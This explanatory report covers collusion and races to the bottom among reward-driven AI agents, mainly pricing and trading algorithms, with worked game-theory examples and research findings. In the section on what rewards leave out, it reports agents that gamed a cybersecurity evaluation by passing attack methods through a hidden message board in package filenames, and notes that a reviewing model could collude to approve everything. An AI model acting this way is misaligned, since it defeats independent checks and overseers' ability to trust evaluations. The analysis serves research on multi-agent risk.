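# Collusion and races to the bottom among reward-driven AI agents

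## How separate rewards can produce collusion or a race to the bottom

An AI agent is software that observes a situation and chooses actions by itself to raise a score or reach a goal. Companies now run many of these agents side by side, such as pricing programs for competing shops, or a coding agent and a second agent that must approve its work. Each agent has a reward signal, which is the number or verdict its developers train it on or tell it to maximise, such as profit, rank or the count of approved tasks. When each agent follows its own reward, the group can end up behaving in ways that nobody asked for.

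Collusion is cooperation among agents that ought to act independently, which benefits them at the expense of a third party, such as customers or a grader. In a race to the bottom, agents compete so hard that each gives up something valuable but unrewarded to keep pace with the others, and the group or the public ends up worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, classifies collusion as cooperation where people wanted competition. It classifies a race to the bottom as a kind of conflict, in which agents with partly different goals end up at an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. The same pair of agents, in the same market, can do either.

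Collusion can be explicit or tacit. Explicit collusion rests on a communicated agreement. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) illustrates it with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern and consider raising their prices together. Tacit collusion arises without a communicated agreement, when agents react to each other's visible actions. Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction may blur for AI systems, whose behaviour can line up because of a common cause even when they exchange no messages.

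### A market with two sellers

Two sellers offer the same good, which costs each of them 10 a unit. A hundred buyers will each pay up to 15 a unit. They buy from the cheaper seller and split equally when the prices match. Each round, both sellers simultaneously set a whole-number price. Economists call this a Bertrand market because the sellers choose prices; in a Cournot market, they choose quantities.

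If both charge 15, each sells 50 units at a margin of 5 and earns 250. This is the monopoly price, the one that maximises the sellers' combined profit. But a seller that drops to 14 sells to all hundred buyers at a margin of 4 and earns 400, while the other earns nothing. The other seller can answer with 13, and so on down to 11, where each earns 50. The undercutting stops there because a seller that cut its price to 10 would make no profit, and one that raised it to 12 would lose every buyer. So 11 is the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round (a Nash equilibrium). Any price above it is supracompetitive.

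When every seller charges 12, each earns 100, and undercutting to 11 also earns 100, so no seller strictly gains by moving from 12 either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies almost the same market, with costs of zero and a finer grid of prices, and proves that equilibrium prices are at most two steps above cost, which is 12 in this example. This section uses 11 as the competitive price from here on because it is the only price at which a seller who changed price alone would earn less.

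### What can hold the price at 15

In a single round, nothing can keep both sellers at 15, because each does better by charging 14 when the other charges 15. When rounds repeat, a seller that cuts its price today faces the other's response tomorrow. The simplest response to threaten is permanent competition, an idea that goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Each seller charges 15 as long as both have done so in every earlier round. If either cuts its price even once, both charge 11 from then on.

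Whether the threat works depends on how much the future counts. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of the next round relative to this one. A seller that sticks to 15 collects 250 now, 250d for the next round, 250d² for the one after, and so on, which adds up to 250/(1 − d). A seller that defects, breaking the pattern for private gain, collects 400 once and then 50 in every later round. Sticking to 15 is at least as good when

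250/(1 − d) ≥ 400 + 50d/(1 − d).

Multiplying through by (1 − d) gives 250 ≥ 400 − 350d, and so d ≥ 150/350, or 3/7, about 0.43. The defector gains 150 today and loses 200 in every later round, so defecting pays only if the seller values each round at less than 3/7 of the one before. The threat is also credible, because once both sellers are at 11, neither gains by leaving. An expected fine for joint pricing would lower the 250 and raise the threshold.

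The threshold of 3/7 is specific to this example, but other models give similar values. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives a threshold of 1/2 for two sellers who can undercut each other by a tiny amount and who earn nothing once they compete. The whole-number prices in this example reduce the gain from undercutting, which lowers the threshold, but they also leave each seller 50 during the price war, which raises it somewhat. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market where the two products differ slightly and the cheaper seller does not win every customer. There, the same threat deters undercutting from a discount factor of about 0.4. Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each has a smaller share of the joint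 profit to protect and more customers to take from the others. A third seller raises the threshold in the example to 7/11, about 0.64.

A firm that cares about money should easily meet the requirement of a discount factor of at least 3/7. If the discount factor reflects only interest, 3/7 corresponds to an interest rate of 133 per cent per round, and a round may be a day or an hour. A chance that the market closes after any given round has the same effect as extra impatience, but it would have to be large to matter here. A developer who trains a pricing program by trial and error chooses d directly, whereas a language model instructed to maximise profit has no explicit discount factor. In *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, a survey of such systems, Ghaemi argues that they are patient enough for collusion because they are designed to maximise discounted future rewards.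 That conclusion seems premature, because we have to run a language model to find out how patiently it behaves over fifty rounds of pricing.

The more fragile assumption is that a seller learns of a price cut at once and can respond in the next round. If both sellers instead fix their prices for seven rounds at a time, a defector gets 400 in each of seven rounds before the other can respond. The condition then becomes d⁷ ≥ 3/7, so d has to be at least 0.89. Fast repricing therefore strengthens the threat of retaliation, even though it looks like a sign of competition.

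Hidden prices matter in a less obvious way. With exactly a hundred buyers in every round, a seller at 15 that suddenly sells nothing can infer the rival's cut without ever seeing it. Now let there be a one-in-five chance that no buyers turn up at all. Zero sales could mean a cut or bad luck, and the sellers have to punish both, since otherwise every defector could hide behind bad luck. Adapting the calculation in Ivaldi and colleagues to the example, the threshold is 3/7 divided by 4/5, about 0.54. What is more, a price war breaks out sooner or later even if nobody ever cheats. (Sellers can do better with price wars of limited length, just long enough to deter.)

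Even when every condition holds, the derivation shows only that the sellers *can* sustain a price of 15. With d above 3/7, charging any price from 11 to 15 for ever is stable. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which of these outcomes an industry will reach. Researchers therefore run experiments on AI agents, some of which learn to punish price cuts without being instructed to.

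### The same market under other rewards

So far, each seller's reward has been its own profit. We now change what the sellers are rewarded for and keep the buyers, costs and prices the same.

Suppose each seller's reward is the pooled profit of both. A cut from 15 to 14 now lowers the reward from 500 to 400, because the other seller loses more than the defector gains. The two sellers are in effect one monopolist, and can sustain the high price without threats or patience. They can still fail to find the best price. If both start at 11, neither can increase the reward by raising its price alone, since every buyer goes to the other.

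Now suppose a prize goes to the seller with the higher profit. A tie at 15 is then worth no more than a tie at 11, so the sellers gain nothing by keeping prices high together. A seller can still win the prize by undercutting its rival. One way to model this is to set each seller's reward to its own profit minus the rival's. The table also includes a halfway case, in which the reward subtracts only half of the rival's profit.

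| What the reward pays for | Both at 15 | Undercutting to 14 | Both at 11 | Discount factor needed to hold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled profit | 500 | 400 | 100 | none |
| Own profit | 250 | 400 | 50 | 3/7 (0.43) |
| Own profit minus half the rival's | 125 | 400 | 25 | 11/15 (0.73) |
| Own profit minus the rival's | 0 | 400 | 0 | impossible |

All four rows follow from one formula. If the reward is own profit minus w times the rival's profit, the argument about permanent competition gives d ≥ (3 + 5w)/(7 + w). Pooling is the case w = −1, where the right-hand side is negative, so every discount factor d satisfies the condition. At w = 1 the threshold is 1, so no discount factor below 1 satisfies it.

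If designers try to prevent collusion by rewarding agents for beating each other, they also reward agents for harming each other. If an action costs an agent 10 and its rival 40, an agent rewarded for its own profit loses 10 by taking it, while an agent rewarded for its lead over the rival gains 30. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that selecting AI systems by their performance relative to others could favour traits such as deception, aggression and spite. The pricing example does not show this incentive to harm because its sellers can only set prices.

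People respond to the reward rule roughly as the table implies, though less neatly. Bruttel and Schudy (2017), in *Competition within firms*, put 80 students into 16 groups of five. In each group, four students played subsidiaries that chose quantities in a common Cournot market for 25 rounds, and the fifth played a parent firm that kept a fifth of the joint profit and divided the rest however it liked. Full cooperation would have earned a group about 2,450 points a round, and ordinary Cournot competition about 1,568. Some parents paid subsidiaries in proportion to their own profits, which recreates the reward for own profit, while others shared the money more or less equally, which pools the reward. Six of the 16 groups averaged closer to the cartel profit than to the competitive one, and all six had parents who leaned towards equal sharing.

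Several groups that used equal sharing stayed near the competitive level, so the rule was not enough by itself. The parents also chose their own rule, and those who saw why equal sharing works may have been cleverer in other ways or had cleverer subsidiaries. The experiment therefore isolates the rule's effect less cleanly than random assignment would have. It is still decent evidence that the same market can look like a cartel or like competition depending on how the parent divides the money.

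AI developers face this choice when they train agents in groups. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, links each kind of training to its own hazard. Fully cooperative training may make agents defer to one another. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent played an important role in unsanctioned coordination among its own agents. Where the reward depends on an agent's apparent share of a joint result, Anderson expects free-riding and false claims of credit, and predicts that agents will obscure their work so that others cannot take it over. According to Anderson, competitive training invites exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents.

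### What the reward leaves out

A miscalibrated reward is a reward signal that encourages conduct its designer does not want, usually because it leaves out harm to others. In the two-seller market, the good is worth 15 to each buyer, so at a price of 11 each buyer gains 4, or 400 in total. At a price of 15 the buyers gain nothing, but a reward based only on a seller's own profit does not count their loss of 400.

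A profit reward ignores buyers' interests, but in most markets this does no damage because rivals protect buyers by undercutting each other. People therefore don't normally call profit a miscalibrated reward, but it becomes one when that protection fails, for example when two patient sellers can watch each other's prices. Because miscalibration depends on both the reward and the setting, a developer cannot detect it by reading the reward alone or by testing one agent by itself.

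Outside markets, the missing item may be the independence of a check. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for making AI safe rely on systems *not* cooperating, as when one model looks for faults in another's work. If both earn more when the work passes, approving everything is their equivalent of charging 15. The same omission can affect agents that are supposed to work on a test separately. In August 2026 OpenAI researchers described agents that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, used filenames in a software package manager they had broken into as a hidden message board, where they shared methods of attack. According to Anderson, the group's aim stayed modest throughout: to get hold of the answers to the evaluation. A score that counts right answers gives no credit for having found them alone. (Public details of the case were incomplete when he wrote, and outside investigations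 were still under way.)

The reward may also omit quality, which can lead to a race to the bottom. Falling prices alone do not count as one. When the two sellers' prices fall from 15 to 11, the sellers lose 400 in total and the buyers gain 400, so no value is lost. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that low prices usually benefit consumers. The exception, which it considers rare, is when a dominant firm sells below cost, drives out its rivals, and then charges above-market prices for a substantial time.

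The example produces a race to the bottom only if something besides the price is at stake. Suppose that each unit's cost of 10 includes 2 for a safety test, that the test is worth 5 to a buyer, and that buyers cannot see whether a seller has done it. Both sellers start at a price of 11 and earn 50. One skips the test, cutting its cost to 8, then lowers its price to 10 and takes the whole market for a profit of 200. The other has to skip the test too or sell nothing. Competition then lowers the price to 9, one step above the new cost, and each seller earns 50 again. Buyers pay 2 less than before but lose a test worth 5, a net loss of 300 across a hundred buyers.

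An agreement between the two sellers to keep the test would have left the buyers better off and the sellers no worse. It would have required the same abilities as an agreement to charge 15, namely watching the rival and punishing it for breaking the agreement. Training agents never to coordinate, in order to prevent collusion, would therefore also prevent the good agreement. The good agreement differs from the bad one in its effect on the buyers, who take no part in either.

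### The profit-gain index

To compare experiments with different costs, prices and numbers of buyers, researchers need a common scale. Calvano and colleagues use one that other sections will call the profit-gain index. It is the share of the distance from competitive profit to monopoly profit that the sellers reach:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

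The index is 0 under full competition and 1 under full monopoly. If both sellers in the example charge 13, each earns 150, and the index is (150 − 50)/(250 − 50) = 0.5.

A positive index is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks, partly because sellers can choose only from a grid of allowed prices. At a price of 12 the index is 0.25, yet 12 is an equilibrium in a single round, so two sellers with no memory and no interest in the future could keep charging it indefinitely. Calvano and colleagues note the same effect in their market, where rounding the competitive price up to the nearest allowed price gives an index of about 0.12.

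The larger difficulty is that high prices can have other causes. Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment, such as the threat of 11 above. But prices can also be high because the programs learn poorly. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which Waltman and Kaymak found that output was even further below the competitive level when their learning programs had no memory or foresight, and so could not have been punishing anyone. Those programs had perhaps failed to learn that they could earn more. The distinction matters because a firm will presumably replace a pricing program that earns less than it could, but keep one that colludes well.

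Arunachaleswaran and colleagues dispute that these are the only two possibilities. In their model, the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, a standard kind of learning program that in the long run does about as well as the best single price would have. The second seller draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, so it never reacts to the first. They prove that if the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing purely at random, both sellers earn a constant fraction of the monopoly profit, no matter how fine the price grid is. The fractions in the proofs are small, but their numerical work suggests that prices reach at least about 0.74 of the monopoly level.

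The two-seller market can show a small version of the mechanism. Suppose seller B ignores seller A's prices and charges 11 in four rounds out of five and 15 in the fifth, at random. A's best fixed price is then 14. At that price A sells nothing when B charges 11 and earns 400 when B charges 15, for an average of 80. No other price averages more than 60. B earns 100 in each round it charges 11, so it also averages 80. If B moved to 13 permanently, A's program would gradually learn to charge 12, and B would have no customers. Both sellers therefore average 80, compared with 50 under competition, which gives an index of 0.15, and buyers pay 11.60 on average. Neither program contains a threat, so a rule against pricing software with built-in punishments would not cover them.

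## Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

Two patient sellers can keep prices high by threatening a price war. Between 2020 and 2023, economists studied whether pricing programs would discover this by themselves, mostly using Q-learning, a simple method from 1989 for learning from rewards. In the best-known experiment, Calvano and colleagues found that their programs ended up charging high prices, and that when one program cut its price, the other responded with a short price war. Researchers have since reproduced both findings and used the same kind of program to simulate stock market traders and to test marketplace rules. They disagree about whether the price wars keep prices high or the programs just never learned how much they could gain by undercutting.

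### How a Q-learner sets its price

A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for a situation s, each column for a price a that the seller could charge, and the cell Q(s, a) holds an estimate of all the profit, present and future, that will follow from charging a in situation s. After each round the program revises the one cell it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

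Here π is the profit the seller has just earned and s′ is the situation it now faces. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the row for s′, across every price a′ the seller could charge next. The discount factor δ works like d in the two-seller example. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a new experience shifts the old estimate.

The main runs use α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose a cell contains 6.00, the seller earns 0.32, and the highest value in the next row is 6.40. The new estimate is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.40, so the cell moves 15 per cent of the way from 6.00 to 6.40, which brings it to 6.06. The other cells don't change. The program has no model of the market or its rival, only this record of the actions it tried and their results.

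Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in charge of two slightly different products, each costing 1 a unit. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of each product, the 0.25 measures how different the products are (at values near 0 they are interchangeable), and the 1 at the end represents customers who buy neither. The competitive price is about 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.223 a round, and the monopoly price is about 1.925, at which each earns 0.337.

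Sellers choose at the same time from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They remember only the two prices from the previous round, which is just enough to notice a price cut and respond to it. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and, with 15 possible prices to choose in each, 3,375 cells.

Each program sometimes picks a price at random, because always charging the price that looks best would leave most of its table untested. The chance of a random pick in round t is e^(−βt), with β = 0.000004 in the main runs. It starts at 100 per cent, falls to 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and reaches about 2 per cent after a million. Random picks alone visit each cell about 20 times on average. A run ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds. Runs last from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how much the programs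 explore.

### What the programs learned

Across 1,000 runs, the profit-gain index averaged 0.85. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. In about a third of the runs, the pair ended in a repeating price cycle, usually two rounds long, instead of settling on fixed prices.

The index mostly falls where the theory of threats predicts it should. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future rounds, the index dropped to 0.16, barely more than the coarse price grid alone can produce. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish anybody, also priced close to the competitive level. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, and it fell below 0.60 when one seller kept entering and leaving at random. Contrary to the theory, the index creeps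 back up as δ falls below 0.35, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

To find out what kept the prices high, the researchers let a pair of programs settle, then forced one to charge whatever would earn it the most against its rival's current price. This lasted a single round, after which both programs chose for themselves again. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival responded by dropping its price to about 1.54, which was 13 per cent lower but still above the competitive price. It did so whether the forced cut was large or small. The program that had been forced to cut its price also stayed low, charging slightly more than its rival. Both then raised their prices, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven rounds.

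The cut lost the seller money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases, and the demand formula shows why. The best cut, from 1.78 to about 1.62, raises the seller's profit for that round from 0.32 to 0.35. In the next round, with both sellers near 1.54, it earns only about 0.25. That is about 0.07 less than before the cut, more than twice what the cut gained, and more low-profit rounds follow.

No pair of programs learned to punish a price cut with a permanent price war, as in the textbook threat. This makes sense because the programs keep trying prices at random, so one of them would eventually have started a war by accident and trapped both in it.

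Calvano and colleagues had two further reasons for reading the response as punishment. After a small forced price cut, both programs went *below* the reduced price before recovering, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point should raise its price immediately. Harsher responses were also correlated with higher profits across the learning settings, with a coefficient of 0.76.

### Sellers that take turns

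*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) studied Q-learners that took turns setting prices, so each seller's price stayed fixed while the other responded. With few prices to choose from, the sellers could settle on a collusive price that neither gained by leaving. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in cycles in which they undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the undercutting started again.

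In the two-seller market with a cost of 10, such a cycle raises both sellers' profits. Seller A charges 11, and B raises its price to 15 instead of matching it. A then goes to 14, B to 13, A to 12 and B to 11, after which A jumps to 15 and the roles are reversed. Buyers always take the cheaper offer, so over the five rounds they pay 11, 14, 13, 12 and 11, an average of 12.20. Each seller's profit averages 110 a round over time, compared with 50 under steady competition, which gives an index of 0.30. Four of the five moves undercut the rival's price, so an outsider who saw only a few rounds would probably mistake the cycle for healthy competition.

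Calvano and colleagues doubted that a model in which sellers take turns setting prices fits software, which can change a price at any moment. They also pointed out that having to keep a price for two rounds may itself make coordination easier.

### Threats or poor learning?

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised the most direct objection by changing the update rule. A Q-learner learns only about the price it charged. Suppose a seller that cares only about the current round tries 14 when its rival happens to charge 13. It earns nothing and lowers its estimate of what 14 earns. If both sellers later drift to 15, it may never try 14 again, and so never learn that 14 would now earn 400 instead of 250. Prices then stay high without either seller threatening the other.

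Asker and colleagues had their programs calculate what *every* price would have earned in each round and update all the estimates together. Frick (2026) reports in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that this makes the programs learn much faster, and that prices typically fall to the competitive level.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar diagnosis with programs that operate batteries. The programs quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive, and the researchers argue that too little exploration could explain this without any sophisticated strategy. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov then simulated contests in which some more sophisticated programs exploited the seemingly collusive ones. If that holds generally, better pricing software could reduce the problem.

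A third group of critics, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, examined how Q-learning works. In *Artificial Collusion* they conclude that it learns collusive equilibria only over periods too long to matter to a firm, and they object that the experiments commit competitors to the same algorithm. They also showed that a rival's price cut followed by a recovery can come from pairs of strategies that are not in equilibrium. To establish that a threat works, a researcher would have to check every way of deviating, and den Boer and colleagues managed this only for a market with two prices.

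Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that some high prices are spurious and argue that whether collusion is genuine depends on how a program explores. Instead of picking prices at random, a program can start with all its estimates of profit set far too high. Each price it tries then earns less than estimated, so it moves on to the next, and it stops exploring once the estimates have come down. In an earlier working paper, Calvano and colleagues say that the programs of Asker and colleagues differ in using this mechanical exploration, and maintain that random exploration leads to genuine collusion. This distinction casts a little doubt on their own results, because one of the robustness checks in their 2020 paper used high starting values and no random exploration, and they reported almost perfect collusion.

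The reply answers the simplest version of the objection well. If the programs were just failing to discover undercutting, that would not easily explain why prices fall so much when the programs have no memory or give no weight to future profits. The reply does not settle whether the punishment would deter a seller that looked for the best way to cheat.

### How long is a million rounds?

If prices change once an hour, a million rounds take more than a century. Frick therefore tried soft actor-critic, a newer method that replaces the table with neural networks. With this method, each experience also adjusts the estimates for nearby prices, and the program explores most where its estimates are least certain. In the same market, the programs learned to punish price cuts enough to make a one-round cut unprofitable within about 50,000 rounds, or just under six years of hourly pricing.

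They appeared in only 36 per cent of the tests, and even that figure overstates the method's success, because 41 per cent of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from undercutting. The profit-gain index averaged about 0.30, less than the 0.40 that sellers would get by pricing at random. In the better runs, Frick finds a price war followed by a gradual recovery, so fast learning of punishments is possible but far from reliable.

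Firms could also do the slow part of the learning in private. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a 2025 experimental paper, trains its programs against each other before deployment, on the grounds that this produces strategies that work against many kinds of opponent. In pricing, however, programs trained this way seem to learn mostly how to collude with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues split up their trained pairs and matched each program with one it had not trained with, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time, but for firms this relearning would happen at real prices.

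### The price war under closer inspection

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs in the market of the 2020 experiment, switched learning off, and repeated the forced price cut. The original result held up. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, prices recovered in 1,006, and the cut lost money in 92 per cent. (Their index measures prices instead of profits. It averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78 and a profit-gain index of about 0.87.)

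Then they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level for a round, which sends customers to its rival. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, and the same recovery followed. Epivent and Lambin had already noticed this reaction. A collusive scheme could in principle punish any departure from the agreed price, including an increase, but human cartels do not normally do so.

The recovery is also weak evidence. Once learning is off, the last pair of prices determines the next, so each of the 225 possible price pairs leads along a single path. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, all 225 paths end in the same place. Prices in those cases will return there whatever disturbed them. They may pass through low prices on the way, because the table does not record which prices are close to each other. This weakens the argument based on prices falling further after a small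 cut. Even tables filled with random numbers brought prices back in 70 per cent of trials, though they took 14 rounds on average instead of 5.

The drop in price still costs the undercutter money, whatever causes it, so the question is whether a smarter deviation would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan for each seller against its partner's frozen table. On average, this plan earned 17.5 per cent more than carrying on as before, and at least one seller could gain in all but one pair. They also matched each program with a scripted seller that cooperates until its rival undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut the scripted seller, and they never regained its cooperation. The researchers could write a working threat into a table by hand, so the table itself did not prevent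 the programs from having one.

These numbers conflict with the 2020 paper, in which about half the runs ended with both programs playing a best response to each other and the average shortfall was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original check allowed a seller to change only one price before going back to its learned strategy. A longer series of changes can raise profit even when no single change does. They also trained the programs differently, stopping after two million rounds and restarting from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to show how large the gap is, but it probably isn't zero.

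The price war seems to deter a clumsy cheat but not a clever one, which makes these high prices more vulnerable to a smarter competitor than a true cartel's would be. In a real market, deterring clumsy cheats may still be enough for quite a while, because a firm cannot see its rival's table and would have to search for the better plan at its own expense.

How far the results extend beyond this one market is less clear. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) found that patient Q-learners hold prices constant and above the competitive level even when they can see demand change. But a finer price grid weakens collusion, and estimates of how much differ widely. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found an index of 0.70. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who kept the training time fixed, got a result equivalent to roughly 0.37.

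Learning methods other than Q-learning often compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard methods, none of them Q-learning, against each other as a benchmark for language-model sellers. In their market, the cheaper seller wins every customer. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB had ended near the competitive price. When two UCB programs faced each other, prices stayed close to the maximum.

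The same method can give opposite results. Frick reports that PPO, a widely used training method, reaches an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices regardless of what the rival does. In the markets that Bichler and colleagues studied, PPO moved towards the competitive price. Run length may explain some of the difference, since a program can look collusive for thousands of rounds only because it has not finished learning.

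### High prices without threats, and what the law could test for

The no-threat result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, which featured in Quanta Magazine's article of October 2025, fits neither side of this dispute.

Scale prices so that cost is 0 and the monopoly price is 1. One seller uses a no-regret program, and the second picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The first seller's best single price is 1/2, which wins the customer half the time and earns 1/4 on average. The second seller wins whenever it draws a price below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. Buyers therefore pay an average of 3/8 of the monopoly price, whereas competition would have brought the price down to nearly 0. A better mix of random prices raises that average to the 0.74 mentioned earlier.

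The learner shares in the gain because its rival can make good money only by charging high prices fairly often, and the learner could have profited by undercutting those prices. A no-regret program must earn at least as much as that undercutting would have earned.

This could still be a mistake by one of the sellers, but a stronger result holds if the learner has a stricter guarantee, called no swap regret. This means that, for each price it charged, it could not have gained noticeably by switching to some other price in all the rounds where it charged that one. The second seller's best fixed mix of prices is then very nearly its best choice among all possible programs, including ones that make threats. The learner's program is also very nearly a best response to that mix. Neither firm can gain much by changing its software, so the high prices last.

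The second seller avoids steady undercutting because the learner would eventually lower its price too. Competitors are supposed to respond to a rival's price cuts this way. One can object that the learner's response is an implicit threat, but a law that treated it as one would forbid competition.

This is a problem for any legal test that looks for threats. Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a replica of the market, which they cannot do with a human manager. A test that used a forced price cut would clear the seller that sets random prices, because that seller never reacts. It would flag most of the Q-learners, whose reaction looks like retaliation, although they also react this way to a price rise. Buyers overpay in both cases, so the test would not reliably identify overpricing.

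Auditors can instead check whether each seller passed up profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes auditing for calibrated regret, also called swap regret. The weaker no-regret standard is not enough, because two sellers can both meet it while charging high prices, which is impossible if both have vanishing calibrated regret.

In the two-seller market, seller B charges 11 in four rounds out of five and 15 in the fifth, while A's program settles on 14. A passes the audit, but B fails because it averages 80 a round when it could have earned 300 by charging 13 against the prices A actually set. Yet B is right that A would respond, and at a steady 13 it would soon have lost its customers to A. To pass, B would have to set prices as though A would never respond, even though it knows otherwise. This requirement protects buyers, and a regulator would have to defend it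 to firms that had neither made a threat nor agreed to anything.

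## Trading bots in simulated stock markets

The pricing programs in the last section could see what their rivals charged, but a trader in a stock market sees only one price, which moves with everybody's orders, including some placed more or less at random. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market and found that Q-learners could still collude, in two different ways. When prices contained little randomness, the bots learned to punish a trader whose orders moved the price too far. When prices contained a lot, the bots all learned to avoid large orders after some bad luck with them, and they earned more as a result.

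### Why informed traders gain by holding back

The simulated market extends a standard model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. The bots play informed traders, who know what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, perhaps because they need cash. Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset, buying when its price is below the long-run average and selling when it is above. The market maker sees the combined orders of the bots and the noise traders, but not who placed which. It tries to set a price close to the asset's value while holding little stock itself. Each asset lasts for one round, like an option about to expire, and a new one replaces it.

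Suppose such assets are worth 100 on average, and two bots learn that the current one is worth 112. Every 100 units ordered raises the price by 1. If each bot orders 400, the price rises to 108, and each earns 4 a unit, or 1,600 in total. If each orders only 300, the price rises to 106, and each earns 6 a unit, or 1,800 in total. They earn more by buying less because each bot's orders raise the price the other pays.

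In this Cournot market, a cartel would have each bot order 300, but as usual each bot can gain by ordering more. If one orders 450 while the other stays at 300, it earns 2,025 and the other's profit falls to 1,350. In the competitive outcome, each orders 400 and neither can gain by changing its own order. If the bots could see each other's orders, the threat of permanent competition would keep them at 300 as long as their discount factor was at least 9/17, about 0.53.

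### Punishing through the price

The bots cannot see each other's orders, but they remember the last round's price and the asset's value in that round. If the price was 107.5 when it should have been 106, a bot probably ordered too much, but the noise traders may instead have happened to buy 150 units. The price can therefore support a threat to punish over-ordering only if random orders are small.

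Dou and colleagues explain step by step how Q-learners, which do not reason like this, could arrive at the same behaviour. Early on, while the bots order at random, large orders earn the most. Both bots come to prefer them, compete hard, and gradually lower their estimates of what large orders earn. Through occasional random picks, they then find that small orders earn more after a moderate price movement. When both bots place small orders, the next price movement is moderate too, so they keep placing small orders. After a large price movement, the bots still find that large orders earn the most, and this preference, left over from early learning, works as the punishment.

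With two bots, a discount factor of 0.95 and little noise, the profit-gain index averaged about 0.75 across 1,000 runs. The researchers then added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the trained bots. An order worth 0.25 per cent of a bot's usual trade did not change what the bots did next. After orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent, both bots traded aggressively in the next round. The response was about the same for all three sizes, and in the round after, the bots still traded slightly more than usual. When the researchers forced one bot to trade more for a single round, it gained at first, but then both bots traded aggressively and lost money.

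Deleting the last price from the bots' memory was the most convincing test, and it brought the index down to zero. The bots evidently needed to watch the price to keep their profits up. They did not react to the smallest shock, but this is weaker evidence of a deliberate-looking threshold, because the bots see prices in only 31 steps and an order that small would rarely move the price from one step to the next.

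These shocks also all pushed the price in the direction a cheating bot would have, so they cannot rule out that the trading bots behave like the pricing programs Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, which "punished" changes in the harmless direction as well. Dou and colleagues found no local change of strategy that would raise profits, but a longer plan might, as it did against the pricing programs.

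### One unlucky round

When there are many random orders, the last price reveals little about what the other bot did, and the bots never learn to punish each other. Their profits still stay above the competitive level.

Go back to the two bots that each order 400. Bot A has correctly estimated that an order of 400 earns 1,600 on average and an order of 300 earns 1,500. To keep the arithmetic short, let A ignore future rounds and give each new result a weight of 0.1. Now the noise traders happen to buy 600 units. The price goes to 114, which is 2 more than the asset is worth, and A loses 800. Its new estimate for an order of 400 is

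0.9 × 1,600 + 0.1 × (−800) = 1,360.

That is less than 1,500, so A switches to 300. From then on A updates only its estimate for 300, and its estimate for 400 stays at 1,360 until it picks 400 again at random.

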